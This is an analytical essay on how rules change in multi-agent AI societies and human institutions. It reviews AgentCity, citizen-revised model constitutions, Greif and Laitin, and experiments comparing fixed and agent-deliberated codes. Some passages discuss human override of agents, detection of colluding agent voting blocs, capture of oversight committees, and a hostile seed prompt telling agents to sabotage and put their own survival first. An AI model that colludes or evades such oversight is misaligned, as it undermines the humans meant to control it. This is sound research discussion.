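A society can have many centres and still be poorly governed. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an ecosystem in which individuals run their own agents and connect them over the internet. More than 770,000 agents had registered on its social network, Moltbook, but only about 12% were active during the period that researchers studied. Ruan derived a list of 64 institutional functions from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons and found public evidence for at most 19% of them, with a plausible range of 17–30%. Political institutions were among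 the weakest, and nothing coordinated the institutions that did exist. The percentage depends heavily on Parsons's scheme, and Ruan also designs governance systems for agents, so an independent count would be useful. Still, it is plausible that OpenClaw has many independent actors and hardly any procedure by which they could change a common rule.

### The case for a defined process of change

Frey and colleagues argue that a digital institution should define explicitly how it changes and give several kinds of stakeholder a part in those decisions. They blame major problems at prominent platforms on the failure to do this. Polls, suggestion boxes and ticket systems don't meet their standard unless the constitution gives them a formal role. They reason, partly from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), that a system has to be able to change with its environment and that the people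 affected often notice a mismatch before the designer does.

Frey and colleagues criticize an engineering approach in which a designer adjusts incentives until users behave as intended. Its proponents do recommend user participation, arguing that users comply more readily with rules they consider legitimate. Frey and colleagues reply that a superficial consultation could produce the same effect, so this argument gives a designer no reason to share power.

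The attack on The DAO in 2016 shows what can happen without a defined process for changing the rules. A hacker diverted millions of dollars from this investment project, which ran on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. After weeks of debate, the Ethereum Foundation called a kind of vote, and the community then forked the ledger to undo the theft. Opponents said the code should be the final authority even when it was flawed. The community had to invent a procedure during the crisis, and the Foundation, a central body that was supposed to be unnecessary, played a large part.

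A second case comes from Colorado, which requires cannabis businesses to track every plant from seed to sale in a system called METRC. METRC's designers treated the cannabis supply chain like any other. There weren't enough tags, the database was often unavailable, and new products didn't fit its categories. The regulator then held meetings with growers, retailers and technologists, and the system got a better interface that let businesses connect their own software. METRC stabilised, and twelve other states adopted it.

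The meetings probably helped, though new software often becomes more reliable after a bad launch anyway. The users also seem to have advised the regulator without gaining a vote, so this case is better evidence for consultation than for shared power. Minecraft also fits poorly with the case for shared power, since it appears to do well with autocratic servers that players can easily leave. Together, the three cases support having a defined process more strongly than they support including everyone in it.

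### Options for a society of agents

**The developer alone.** If one company owns all five fishers, it can reasonably keep the power to change every rule. It can act quickly in an emergency, and everyone knows whom to blame. This arrangement works less well when the agents have different owners, because no developer can edit all the prompts. The developer may also misunderstand local conditions, as METRC's designers did, and the agents' owners have little reason to rely on promises the developer can revoke.

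**The agents alone.** The agents see the stock every month and can respond at once, as the members did in Pitt and colleagues' simulation. But they can all make the same mistake, or set up a committee that excludes a minority. They may also ignore people outside the society. If all five owners want a quick profit, the agents could vote unanimously to empty a lake that a village depends on.

**Specialised legislators.** A separate lawmaker can keep the rules consistent and need not have a stake in the resource being regulated. The legislative module in *Law in Silico* is one example, and GovSim-SelfGovern tests an extreme version in which one agent is a dictator. A single legislator also gives an attacker a single target. Someone else must have the power to dismiss the legislator from the start.

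**Outside stakeholders.** The agents' decisions may harm owners, customers and neighbours in ways the agents don't notice. A vote or veto would protect these people, but people decide slowly, and every additional veto adds to the hold-out problem. They could reasonably vote on whether the lake must always keep a reserve of 40 tons, but they can't hold a public consultation every time the limit moves from eight tons to seven.

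**Mixed tiers.** The remaining option sorts rules into tiers and lets different parties change each tier. Agents might adjust the catch limit, owners might change the voting rule, and villagers might have a veto over the reserve. This seems the most promising arrangement for agents with several owners, because agents can respond quickly to changes in the stock, while people must consent to changes that would be hard to undo. The parties will argue over which tier a rule belongs to. Whoever controls a lower tier may also use it to weaken a higher one, as Gafni feared, and whoever controls the top tier can take back the powers given to the others.

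### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed design with mixed tiers. In its proposed economy, agents with different owners divide large jobs into tasks, bid for them and get paid. Agents make the laws, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge and punish. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) presents the same separation of powers and bases it on the principle, drawn from Montesquieu, Locke and the founders of the United States, that no single actor should hold all the authority.

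The laws are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. They fall into three tiers.

| Tier | What it settles | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundational contracts | The economy's mandate, its hard limits, the identity of agents and the powers of officials | Humans |
| Meta-contracts | The procedures for making laws, carrying them out and judging disputes | Humans |
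| Operational contracts | How to divide a job, with budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Agents |

In terms of the fishery example, AgentCity's agents can change the limit L but not the quota q, while Artikis's agents could change both. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that they claim self-government only for legislation about tasks, not for institutional reform. Humans also set the rules on reputation, so agents can't vote to make their own evaluation more lenient.

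An operational law goes through these steps:

1. At least five agents sponsor a proposal.
2. Official agents, called clerks, publish performance data, take a straw poll and run up to three rounds of debate in a random speaking order.
3. Each agent ranks all the proposals. The vote is valid only if 60% of the agents take part, and every agent has one vote regardless of its wealth or reputation.
4. A program checks the winner against the foundational rules on four points: its budget, whether agents have the necessary abilities, whether it respects the separation of powers, and whether its tasks depend on one another consistently.
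5. A clerk fills in a standard contract, and a program compares it with the approved proposal item by item. Any mismatch leads to rejection.

The votes are counted by Copeland's method, which compares the proposals in pairs and picks the one that wins the most comparisons. Suppose 60 out of 100 fishing agents vote on three possible limits:

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
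| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 | 10 tons | 8 tons | 6 tons |
| 22 | 6 tons | 8 tons | 10 tons |
| 12 | 8 tons | 6 tons | 10 tons |

If only first choices counted, ten tons would win. Under Copeland's method, eight tons wins because it beats ten by 34 votes to 26 and six by 38 to 22. This is a sensible compromise, although only 34 of the 100 agents said they prefer it to ten tons. Copeland's method also picks a winner from whatever is on the ballot, so "no change" should be one of the options.

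The compliance check blocks an unlawful proposal before it takes effect, but it can apply only the limits that humans thought to write down. For example, the foundational contract caps each agent's catch at a tenth of the stock. Without that clause, a ten-ton limit could pass on a lake with 80 tons of fish.

Agents can also vote insincerely. Ruan and Zhang cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that no reasonable way of choosing among three or more options is immune to this unless one voter is a dictator. They therefore aim to make manipulation harder and to detect coalitions. A program flags agents with unusually similar rankings and delays a proposal if a suspected bloc holds a decisive share of the votes.

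This test could flag many innocent agents. Five proposals can be ranked in 120 ways, and 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, so about 41 pairs would submit identical rankings even if every agent ranked at random. Ruan and Zhang calibrate the test by assuming that independent rankings are uncorrelated, which is doubtful for agents that share a model or recognise the same good idea.

A human Override Panel, with a quorum of at least five, has authority over the agents. It can freeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution. Members must step aside from cases involving an agent they are connected to, and a two-thirds vote can penalise a member. It's odd that a design meant to separate powers lets the same panel amend the constitution and order sanctions under it. The protection against bribery is also weaker than Ruan and Zhang suggest. They estimate that buying the panel would cost 67–80%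 of the value of the economy's mission and call this irrational, but a briber who could capture the full value would still profit at that price.

Nobody appears to have completed an evaluation of AgentCity. The April 2026 paper reports only small feasibility pilots (n = 5) with mock contracts, and says that the main experiments are in progress. In the first, 200 agents are to work for 200 rounds under each of four arrangements, with ten runs of each. Halfway through, the experimenters will add 15 hostile agents (including a voting bloc of five), remove 20 agents with high reputations, and declare one finished job defective. A second experiment will use up to 1,000 agents.

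Even good results would leave the allocation of power largely untested. Humans write the meta-contracts in every arrangement that has them, so the experiment can't show whether agents would do better or worse if they controlled the meta-contracts too. Moving from governance by prompts to governance by contracts also introduces formal legislation and automatic enforcement at the same time, so it will be hard to tell which one caused any improvement. A simulated adjudicator with fixed decision rules replaces the human judges, and it will be more consistent than people are.

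### Citizens and a model's constitution

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) asks who should revise a model's constitution, the document of values that developers use to train it in Constitutional AI. The paper focuses on publicly backed national models, with Denmark as its example, and contrasts them with Anthropic's Claude models, whose constitution the developer writes. The 2023 version of that constitution borrowed from outside sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the current version, Anthropic explains its reasons to Claude. The paper considers this version less legitimate because it has a weaker connection to the people who use the model. Others might value explicit reasons more than borrowed authority, but neither version gives citizens a formal role in amending it.

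In their proposal, any citizen can suggest a provision or challenge an existing one, and a committee of citizens and developers decides. The committee gives every provision one of three labels:

- **Settled:** the members have agreed on a text without serious objection.
- **Contested:** a disagreement about values has survived informed discussion. The document includes a main text and one or more minority texts, with a record of who supported each and why.
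- **Underdetermined:** the document deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the model will operate in countries with conflicting laws.

Anyone who wants a provision labeled "contested" must show that the dispute is about values rather than facts, that more information wouldn't end it, and that it divides social groups and not just individuals. The same committee drafts the main and minority texts, because a separate body might write the minority's version badly. The committee reviews contested provisions at regular intervals and can promote a minority text to the main one. The record also helps outsiders detect capture, because it shows when the same group keeps ending up in the minority.

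Beltoft and colleagues concede that citizens who only submit suggestions have little real power, and that the committee could ignore them. They also accept that nobody democratically authorises whoever first designs the procedure. Metagovernance and polycentricity face the same difficulty at the founding.

#### When bad actors capture the committee

To test the proposal, Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers held 25 seats and never acted in bad faith. The other 25 seats went to citizens chosen at random, and the membership stayed fixed for 100 rounds. The simulated participants were simple programs that follow probabilities, not LLM agents.

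In each round, 2% of the citizens propose a provision, which is secretly either harmful or harmless. Honest citizens propose a harmful one 5% of the time, and bad actors trying to capture the document do so 90% of the time. Honest committee members judge harm correctly 85% of the time, while bad ones vote for the harmful side 95% of the time. A provision passes with half the votes. Other bad actors try dilution, flooding the committee with false claims that provisions are contested.

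A run succeeds if at most 10% of the adopted provisions are harmful. At least 95% of runs succeeded with up to 55% bad actors among the citizens when the bad actors attempted capture, up to 80% when they used dilution, and up to 65% when half used each strategy. With 60% bad actors attempting capture, more than a quarter of runs failed, even though the median run had only 2% harmful provisions.

The number of seats reserved for developers matters most. The next table shows the median share of harmless provisions when at least 75% of citizens are bad actors using a mixture of the two strategies.

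| Seats held by developers | Share of harmless provisions |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. With m bad members on the committee, a harmful provision can expect

0.15(50 − m) + 0.95m = 7.5 + 0.8m

votes. It needs 25, so it will usually pass once there are about 22 bad members. If developers hold half the seats, the attackers need 22 of the 25 citizen seats. If developers hold three-quarters, there aren't enough citizen seats to reach 22.

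The result therefore rests on the assumption that developers are honest. If all 25 developers were bad actors and every citizen was honest, then by the same probabilities about 23% of adopted provisions would be harmful, and the process would fail. Reserving more seats for developers protects against bad citizens by giving control to the party that the proposal was meant to make more accountable. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces citizens' power.

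The simulated committee is also overloaded. It can handle 20 items a round, and citizens submit 20 new proposals a round, so every claim that a provision is contested adds to the backlog. Even with no bad actors, 465 items were waiting at the end of an average run. Dilution works mostly by making the queue longer, so its 80% threshold could change a lot if the committee had a different capacity.

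Two other simplifications limit what the simulation can show about a document that is revised over time. Bad actors in the simulation don't coordinate, which probably makes the process look safer than it is. The simulated committee can also relabel a provision but cannot repeal one, so the simulation tests how harmful text gets in but not whether a later revision could remove it.

#### One model's document and a society's rules

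A change to a model's constitution takes effect only after developers train the model on the new document, and even then the model may not follow it perfectly. The change can reach every copy of the model in every society it joins, but it doesn't affect agents built on other models. A change to the fishery's rules, such as a new catch limit, can bind all five fishers next month, whoever built them, but it has no force outside the lake.

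Disagreement also has to be handled differently. A model can describe two reasonable views on a contested question, or use a minority text where it fits, but the fishery can't enforce limits of six tons and ten tons at the same time. It could still adopt the practice of recording dissent. If two agents had objected in writing that the ten-ton limit assumed a full lake, the others would have had a replacement ready when the stock fell to 80 tons.

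## Why rules need to change, and what human communities show

Dissenters who have a replacement for the ten-ton limit can help only if their society is prepared to change it. The usual argument for being prepared to change a rule is that it has to fit its environment, which can change while the rule stays the same.

### The argument from fit

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby generalized this argument in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. Anyone who wants to keep a result steady needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. In the fishery, a month might start with 100, 80, 60 or 40 tons of fish. The highest limits that would keep those stocks steady are ten, eight, six and four tons per agent, so a single fixed limit can match only one of the four stocks.

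Elinor Ostrom applied Ashby's law to shared resources. *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (Frey and Sumner, 2018) summarises decades of fieldwork on forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. The self-governing institutions that lasted longest used many types of rule, handled several tasks together and spread authority across several levels. Frey and colleagues add that software makes a poor fit more dangerous, because code is rigid in situations nobody anticipated.

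However, a society can respond to change without changing its rules. If the designer fixed the limit at four tons forever, the stock would hold or grow in all four cases, but the agents would give up 30 tons of fish a month whenever the lake was full. A formula that gives each agent a tenth of the current stock would do better, and it wouldn't need a vote either.

The rule needs revising when something the formula leaves out changes, such as how fast the fish breed. If the fish multiply by g each month, the agents can together take at most 1 − 1/g of the stock without shrinking it. If g fell from 2 to 1.5, each agent's share would have to fall from a tenth to a fifteenth. A formula that already included g would make that cut automatically, as long as someone could measure g. The argument from fit therefore supports revision mainly for changes that the designer could not foresee or measure.

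### Institutions that undermine themselves

Some of those changes come from the rules themselves. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) starts from self-enforcing institutions, which every party has an incentive to uphold. (A self-maintaining voting rule, by contrast, only has to survive a vote.) Whether an institution is self-enforcing depends on conditions such as wealth, military strength and the number of people involved. Greif and Laitin call these conditions quasi-parameters, because people treat them as given from day to day but the institution can slowly change them. An institution reinforces itself if the changes it causes widen the range of circumstances in which people would keep following it, and undermines itself if they narrow that range.

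Suppose each of five agents can catch ten tons of fish a month as long as everyone respects the limit, and the fishery has an 80% chance of continuing from each month to the next. Each agent's future catches are then worth 10 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 40 tons on average. If one breach would end the fishery, an agent whose boat holds 20 tons would gain ten tons by cheating and lose 40, so it obeys. But the agents spend their earnings on bigger boats. Once a boat holds 60 tons, which is everything the other four leave in a full lake, cheating gains 50 tons and the limit is no longer self-enforcing. Neither the rule nor anything outside the fishery has changed; the limit fails because the agents grew rich enough under it to buy bigger boats.

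An institution can be reinforced even when its results are poor. Greif and Laitin's example is a public pension scheme that helps people live longer and leads them to have fewer children. With more pensioners and fewer workers, the scheme pays each member less, but more voters depend on it, so political support grows.

Their main historical case compares medieval Genoa and Venice. In each city, the strongest clans had agreed to govern together and profit from overseas trade. Genoa's clans kept the peace because each was strong enough to deter the others, and their success gradually destroyed that balance:

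1. Trade made the city richer, so control of it became a bigger prize. The clans fortified their neighbourhoods, built up networks of dependants and taught their members to take revenge for slights.
2. From 1154, a threat from the Emperor Frederick Barbarossa gave the clans a reason to stay united. Civil wars in Germany drew him away in 1164, and Genoa sank into civil war, although it had been peaceful without an outside threat before 1154.
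3. In 1194, under pressure from a later emperor, the clans hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a year with his own soldiers and judges. He collected his wages at the end of his term. A clan that seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so he could credibly threaten to help its rivals.
4. The podestà restored order for a time, but the clans still expected to need their weapons and kept strengthening themselves. Eventually he could no longer hold the balance, and the system collapsed.

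In Venice, each clan expected all the others to unite against any clan that tried to take over. Offices and profits went to all the important clans, however well armed they were. To choose the city's leader, the Doge, the Great Council drew a committee of thirty by lot, and nine more rounds of lots and selection followed. No family could have two members on a committee. A clan gained little by arming itself, so the clans became less important and the constitution more secure.

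Genoa's history shows that being able to revise a constitution isn't enough to secure lasting peace. The reform of 1194 stopped the fighting but left the clans with reasons to prepare for more. The comparison with Venice is less convincing as proof of the general theory, because it covers only two cities, chosen for their contrast. Greif and Laitin think Venice's institutions probably owed something to able leaders and to a more equal starting balance between clans, and these two factors could also explain the city's long peace.

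Greif and Laitin also expect change to come late, because people often don't notice a quasi-parameter until a crisis shows that the old behaviour no longer works. A society that reviews its rules only when results get worse would have the same problem. To avoid this, the agents in the fishery would need to track the size of their boats as well as the number of fish.

### The case against frequent revision

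Greif and Laitin's account of why people keep following old rules also shows what people would lose if rules changed often, though they weren't arguing against revision. People use a rule to predict what others will probably do, to avoid thinking through every decision, and to settle on one of several arrangements that could all work. LLM agents lose less than people do when the text changes, because they can read a new rule in seconds, but they would still know less about whether others will obey the new rule than about the old one. An agent that has promised a buyer ten tons a month for half a year can't plan its deliveries if the limit may be different every month.

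Each vote also creates an opportunity for lobbying. It is unclear how much frequent votes worsen the problem, because a rule that will last a month is worth less to a lobbyist than one that will last ten years. Frequent revision probably does the most harm when every campaign uses up a fixed amount of resources, such as the time all the agents spend reading and debating proposals. A society can also make lobbying less effective, as Venice did with repeated lotteries that made it hard for a clan to know whom to pressure.

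The remaining danger is that a society will mistake random variation for a lasting change. Suppose the best catch limit varies from month to month around a steady average, with a standard deviation of one ton, and the agents learn each month's best limit only after the month ends. The table compares three policies by the average squared gap between the limit in force and the best limit.

| Policy | Average stays the same | Average has fallen by two tons for good |
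| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the limit at the original average | 1 | 5 |
| Set it each month to last month's best limit | 2 | 2, from the second month |
| Set it to the mean of the last four months | 1.25 | 1.25, from the fifth month |

If nothing lasting has happened, a society that reacts to every month's result does twice as badly as one that leaves the rule alone. Reacting helps only when the lasting change is larger than the usual monthly variation. Averaging over four months avoids most of the noise, but the limit takes four months to catch up with a real change, and a lake can run dry in that time.

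The best pace of revision depends on how often the environment changes and how noisy the evidence is, so theory alone can't settle this argument. National constitutions with flexible amendment procedures tend to last longer, which favours some flexibility but doesn't show how often a society should change its rules.

### Rules on Minecraft servers

Frey and Sumner measured which rules were associated with success on Minecraft servers, which are small autocracies that compete for players. Between November 2014 and November 2016, their program contacted 370,000 servers several times a day. They excluded large commercial servers and any that were disconnected, lasted less than a month or did not fully report their rules. The remaining 5,216 communities had a median lifespan of eight weeks.

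They measured success by the core group, the number of players who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row. They compared it with the server's maximum number of simultaneous players, which the administrator chooses and which shows how big a community they want. Only 35% of administrators ever attracted a core group larger than themselves, and fewer than 5% attracted more than four players.

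The rules were plugins, ready-made programs that administrators can install. For example, one protects private property by locking players' storage, another limits the size of the world to save disk space, and a third keeps a public history of every object. For each server, Frey and Sumner counted the plugins, the types of rule they represented and the types of problem they addressed, such as bad behaviour or a shortage of computing power.

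Servers built for more players had more rules. Among these larger servers, those that had more rules and covered more types of problem also tended to have a larger core group. Across servers of all sizes, neither the number of rules nor the range of problems they covered was clearly related to success on its own. Larger servers that focused on managing computing resources did particularly well, which makes sense because every extra player slows the game down.

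Frey and Sumner conclude that complex environments call for complex rules, as Ashby's law would suggest. But when they included all their measures in the same model, greater variety in the types of rule was associated with less success on larger servers. They attribute this to overlap between their measures of rule variety and of the problems the rules cover. They also suggest that communities benefit from a strong administrator. Larger servers had more rules that strengthened the administrator's powers, but such rules had no significant relationship with success.

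The direction of causation is also uncertain. Frey and Sumner argue that a server can't keep a large core group unless its administrator has already solved its resource problems. But they acknowledge that an administrator with many loyal players also has more reason to install plugins, and that a talented administrator might both attract players and write good rules.

This study tests the content of rules. The players had no vote, and the main analysis compares servers instead of following each one through changes to its rules. But the study also suggests an alternative to revising rules. If players leave badly run servers and those servers close, the rules in use across all servers can improve even if no administrator changes a plugin. Competition between marketplaces might improve the rules for agents in the same way, provided that the failure of a marketplace doesn't ruin the agents in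 it.

### Moving to a group with sanctions

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach studied this kind of movement in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. The 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. At the start of each round, every participant chose one of two institutions, then received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to that institution's common fund. The experimenters multiplied each fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the institution's members. In an institution with 12 members, a participant got back only 0.13 of each token they contributed, but if all 12 contributed everything, each ended up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

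The participants then received another 20 tokens. In one institution, members could use each of these tokens either to give another member one token or to take three away. The other institution had no sanctions.

Only 37% of participants chose the institution with sanctions in the first round, but 93% chose it in the last. By then its members were contributing 19.3 tokens on average and earning 51.4, while members of the institution without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

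In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European cities. They set three criteria in advance: a large majority had to end up in the institution with sanctions, and its members had to contribute more and earn more than the others. The results met all three in five cities. In Oxford, only 64% chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was not statistically significant. Participants in the original experiment initially disliked sanctions, but in the repeat between 53% and 69% chose them in the first round.

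Societies that revise their rules quickly risk abolishing a rule before its benefits appear. Before round 5, members of the institution with sanctions earned less than the others in the original experiment and in all seven cities, because punishing people is expensive and contributions had not yet risen much. In Valencia, the institution with sanctions did not pull ahead until after round 10. A council that met after four rounds and kept whichever institution's members had earned more would have abolished sanctions everywhere. Even accurate data from those rounds would not have shown the eventual benefit of sanctions, because they needed time to change behaviour.

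Participants in the experiment could only choose between two fixed sets of rules. They could reconsider 30 times, but they couldn't change the price of a punishment or propose a third institution. The earnings may also partly reflect who chose which institution, because the few participants who stayed without sanctions could have been the least cooperative. Lo Iacono and colleagues add that the costs of sanctions in the experiment were arbitrary, so nobody knows how expensive punishment could become before people stopped choosing it. LLM agents also might not choose as people did, because they are reluctant to propose punishment.

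### Whether a vote makes a rule work better

A rule might work better because the people who live under it chose it. Field studies have found that farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they made themselves. But farmers who can agree on rules may be more cooperative to begin with, and might have obeyed imposed rules too.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) separated the two explanations in *Institutions and Behavior*. Participants in groups of four played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player 10.

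The group then voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 points to 48. In some randomly chosen groups, the computer ignored the votes and decided at random whether to impose the fine. The participants learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes had counted, then played ten more rounds. Because everyone had voted, the experimenters could compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the group or the computer had imposed it.

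The fine increased cooperation by 40% more when the group had chosen it. A plausible reason is that the fine works only if players trust one another. Even with the fine, a player does better by cooperating only if they are more than 94% sure that the other will cooperate. A successful vote could raise that confidence in a way that a decision by the computer can't. However, Dal Bó and colleagues found that the effect did not come from what the vote revealed about the other members' views.

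*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019), a reanalysis, shows how much the selection of voters matters. In the first round after the vote, 70% of participants cooperated in groups that had voted in the fine, compared with 47.9% in groups where the computer had imposed it. But people who had voted for the fine made up 75% of the groups that voted it in and 53% of voters overall, and they were twice as likely to cooperate as those who had voted against it. Adjusting for this reduced the gap from 22.1 percentage points to 13.3, which was still statistically significant (p = 0.04). The adjusted figure depends heavily on 20 people who had voted against the fine and got it anyway.

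The same paper describes a second experiment, in which the vote made no clear difference. At the University of York, 216 students added up sets of numbers for 20 minutes. Groups of three either voted between a flat £8 and 25 pence per correct answer, or had the computer choose. Students whose groups had voted for pay per answer got 6.8 more answers right than students whose groups had it imposed, but the adjusted difference was 3.5 and not statistically significant. Students' pay depended only on their own work, so confidence in the others was irrelevant. A vote may therefore help mainly where people's best choice depends on what they expect from others, as it does in a fishery.

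The adjustment used in the reanalysis assumes that members of a group vote independently. In simulations where a vote had no real effect on behaviour, the method still found an effect in about 15% of cases when group members were similar, compared with under 6% when they weren't. Agents that share a model could easily be that similar. An experimenter would do better to let every group vote, override some of the votes at random, as the 2010 experiment did, and then compare groups with the same number of yes votes.

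Both experiments test the effect of giving people the right to choose, using a single vote on one rule that the experimenters had written. They don't show that voters choose well. Only 53% of voters supported the fine, although it made stable cooperation possible. In a review of such experiments, Dal Bó reports further evidence that people's understanding of their environment may affect whether they vote for efficient institutions.

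### Wikipedia's lasting core

Wikipedia comes closer to repeated revision, because its editors have kept adding to and rewriting their policies while using them. *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (Heaberlin and DeDeo, 2016) traces this history. In Frey and Sumner's summary of the result, a core of rules stayed largely unchanged and later rules formed around it.

This resembles entrenchment, but it can develop without a formal amendment threshold. If 50 later policies rely on an early one, anyone who wants to change it has to consider all 50. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the early rule has reinforced itself. Its survival alone can't show whether it lasted because it was a good rule or because replacing it had become too much trouble.

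Control over the rules can become entrenched too. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), a study of other wikis, Shaw and Hill argued that collaborative online projects also tend towards rule by a small group. An open invitation to edit the rules may therefore give most members less influence as a community ages.

Of all these cases, Wikipedia is the most relevant to adaptive governance, since its editors could see how a rule worked and then change it. But there is no comparable project whose editors had to keep their original rules, so it's impossible to tell how much of Wikipedia's success came from revising them.

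## Fixed codes compared with rules that agents revise

Researchers can rerun a simulated society with its original rules frozen, which they can't do with Wikipedia. The experiments closest to this compare two sources of rules. A deliberated constitution consists of rules that the agents propose and vote on while they play. An evolved constitution consists of rules that an automated search finds in advance and the experimenters then impose unchanged. Because an evolved constitution has no amendment procedure, it is clearer to call it a fixed code of conduct.

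### How a search finds a code

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, ran their search on a building game. Six LLM agents in two teams move around a grid of 36 squares. One team needs 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other needs 120 of stone and 30 of gems for a market. Agents see only the squares next to them. Each turn an agent takes one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns a program called the Overseer removes the agent that has deposited least, so an agent can avoid removal by working harder or by harming a rival. Two agents are left after 40 turns.

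A code here is a list of plain-language rules in order of priority. The search goes as follows:

1. It keeps three separate populations of up to ten codes each. All of them start from a hostile code, which tells agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put their own survival first.
2. It picks a code from each population, usually a high-scoring one, and shows it to a language model along with its results. The model rewrites the code.
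3. Six agents play the game twice under the new code, and the search averages the two scores.
4. The new code stays if it is unlike any code in the population, or better than the one it most resembles.
5. Every five rounds, the search copies the best fifth of each population into the next.

After 30 rounds, the code with the highest score wins. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, rewrites the codes and plays the agents, and its weights never change.

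The score, which Kumar and colleagues call the Stability Score, is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C).

P is productivity, the average share of the two projects that the teams complete. V is survival, the share of the six agents alive at the end. C is harm, the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at one. Since the Overseer removes four of the six agents, V can't exceed a third and S can't exceed 0.6.

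Despite its name, the score measures only the stability of outcomes. A society that rewrote its code every turn would score the same as one that never did if both built and fought the same amount and lost the same number of agents.

The search produced a code with seven rules, which Kumar and colleagues compared with three others over ten games each.

| Code | Productivity | Share of actions spent on messages and gifts | Score |
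| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hostile starting code | 26% | 10.2% | 0.000 |
| "Be helpful, be harmless, be honest" | 30% | 62.2% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 51% | 54.7% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 0.9% | 0.556 |

Every code except the hostile one left two survivors, so productivity accounts for nearly all of the difference between the other three. The most valuable evolved rule required an agent carrying something its team needs to deposit it before doing anything else. Under the "honest" code, agents carrying wood stopped to announce where they had found it. Kumar and colleagues argue that specific rules make agents predictable to one another, so they no longer need to talk. That may be right, but the evolved code also includes a rule against unnecessary broadcasts, and the agents may simply have been following it.

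The comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 is less informative than it looks. Kumar and colleagues say its prompt contained the objective, but the printed prompt explains the game and not the score. Claude also had to write four to six rules without seeing any games, while the search had 30 rounds of feedback. A fairer comparison would be with a person or model that could watch some games and revise its draft.

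The search's results also depend on luck. Three searches with a single population ended at 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, and two with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530. The winning code scored 0.577 in the trials that selected it and 0.556 over ten games. Scores often drop like this when a search judges each candidate on two games.

The published description of the game also conflicts with the reported results. With one removal every ten turns, the six agents have 180 turns between them. If each agent gathers one unit per turn, as described, they can't collect the 300 units that the projects need, let alone deposit them, so 91% productivity is impossible. The ranking of the codes may still hold, since all four were presumably tested in the same game, but nobody could reproduce that game from the paper.

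### The first direct comparison

Three of the same researchers, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, then set an evolved code against deliberation in *Internal vs. External*. They again used GPT-OSS-120B, six agents in two teams, and an Overseer that removes one agent every ten turns. There were three games:

- **Gridworld** is the building game, extended to 80 turns.
- **Public goods** lasts 40 rounds. Each agent gets ten tokens a round and puts any number of them into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among the surviving agents. An agent can also spend up to three tokens on punishment, and each one costs the target three. The Overseer removes the poorest agent.
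- **Trading** also lasts 40 rounds. Agents hold different mixtures of five resources and must bargain in pairs for the ones they need. The Overseer removes the agent furthest from its goal.

Each group played with no code, with deliberation or with an evolved code. Under deliberation, agents started with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group voted on them immediately by simple majority, without debate. The agents could revise their rules but not this procedure. For the evolved code, the researchers ran a separate search for each game, starting with an empty code.

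There were ten runs of each combination, 90 in total, and a later test with different pool multipliers added another 90. The table shows the average scores from the first 90 runs.

| Game | No code | Deliberated | Evolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

In gridworld and public goods, the evolved code beat deliberation by far more than chance would explain. Deliberation did significantly better than no code in public goods (p = 0.004) but not in gridworld (p = 0.18). In trading, none of the differences was significant. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a good trade depends on what the two parties hold and want, so a general rule can't add much to an agent's own judgement.

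The main text gives a third as the ceiling on survival in every game, but the appendix lists survival as zero in all 30 gridworld runs. The zero makes sense, because a removal every ten turns leaves nobody after turn 60. The best gridworld society scored 0.500 by completing both projects, but it is hard to call that society stable when all its members were gone.

The comparison was also uneven. The evolved code was complete and applied from the first turn. The deliberating agents played ten turns without rules, then had a few meetings, and the next group started from scratch. The prompt for the search included the scoring formula, while the printed prompts for deliberation identify who is at risk of removal and contain vague questions about stability and cooperation. Because the two ways of writing rules involved different information and very different amounts of practice, the experiment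 doesn't isolate the effect of being able to revise the rules.

### When contributing stops paying

The multiplier test comes closer to that question, because it changes the environment after the search has finished. The researchers imposed the code that the search had found at a multiplier of 1.5 at all three multipliers. At 1.5, six agents that each contribute all ten of their tokens get 15 each per round. At 0.75 they get 7.5 each, and would do better to contribute nothing. The averages match the run-by-run figures in the appendix.

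| Multiplier | No code | Deliberated | Evolved |
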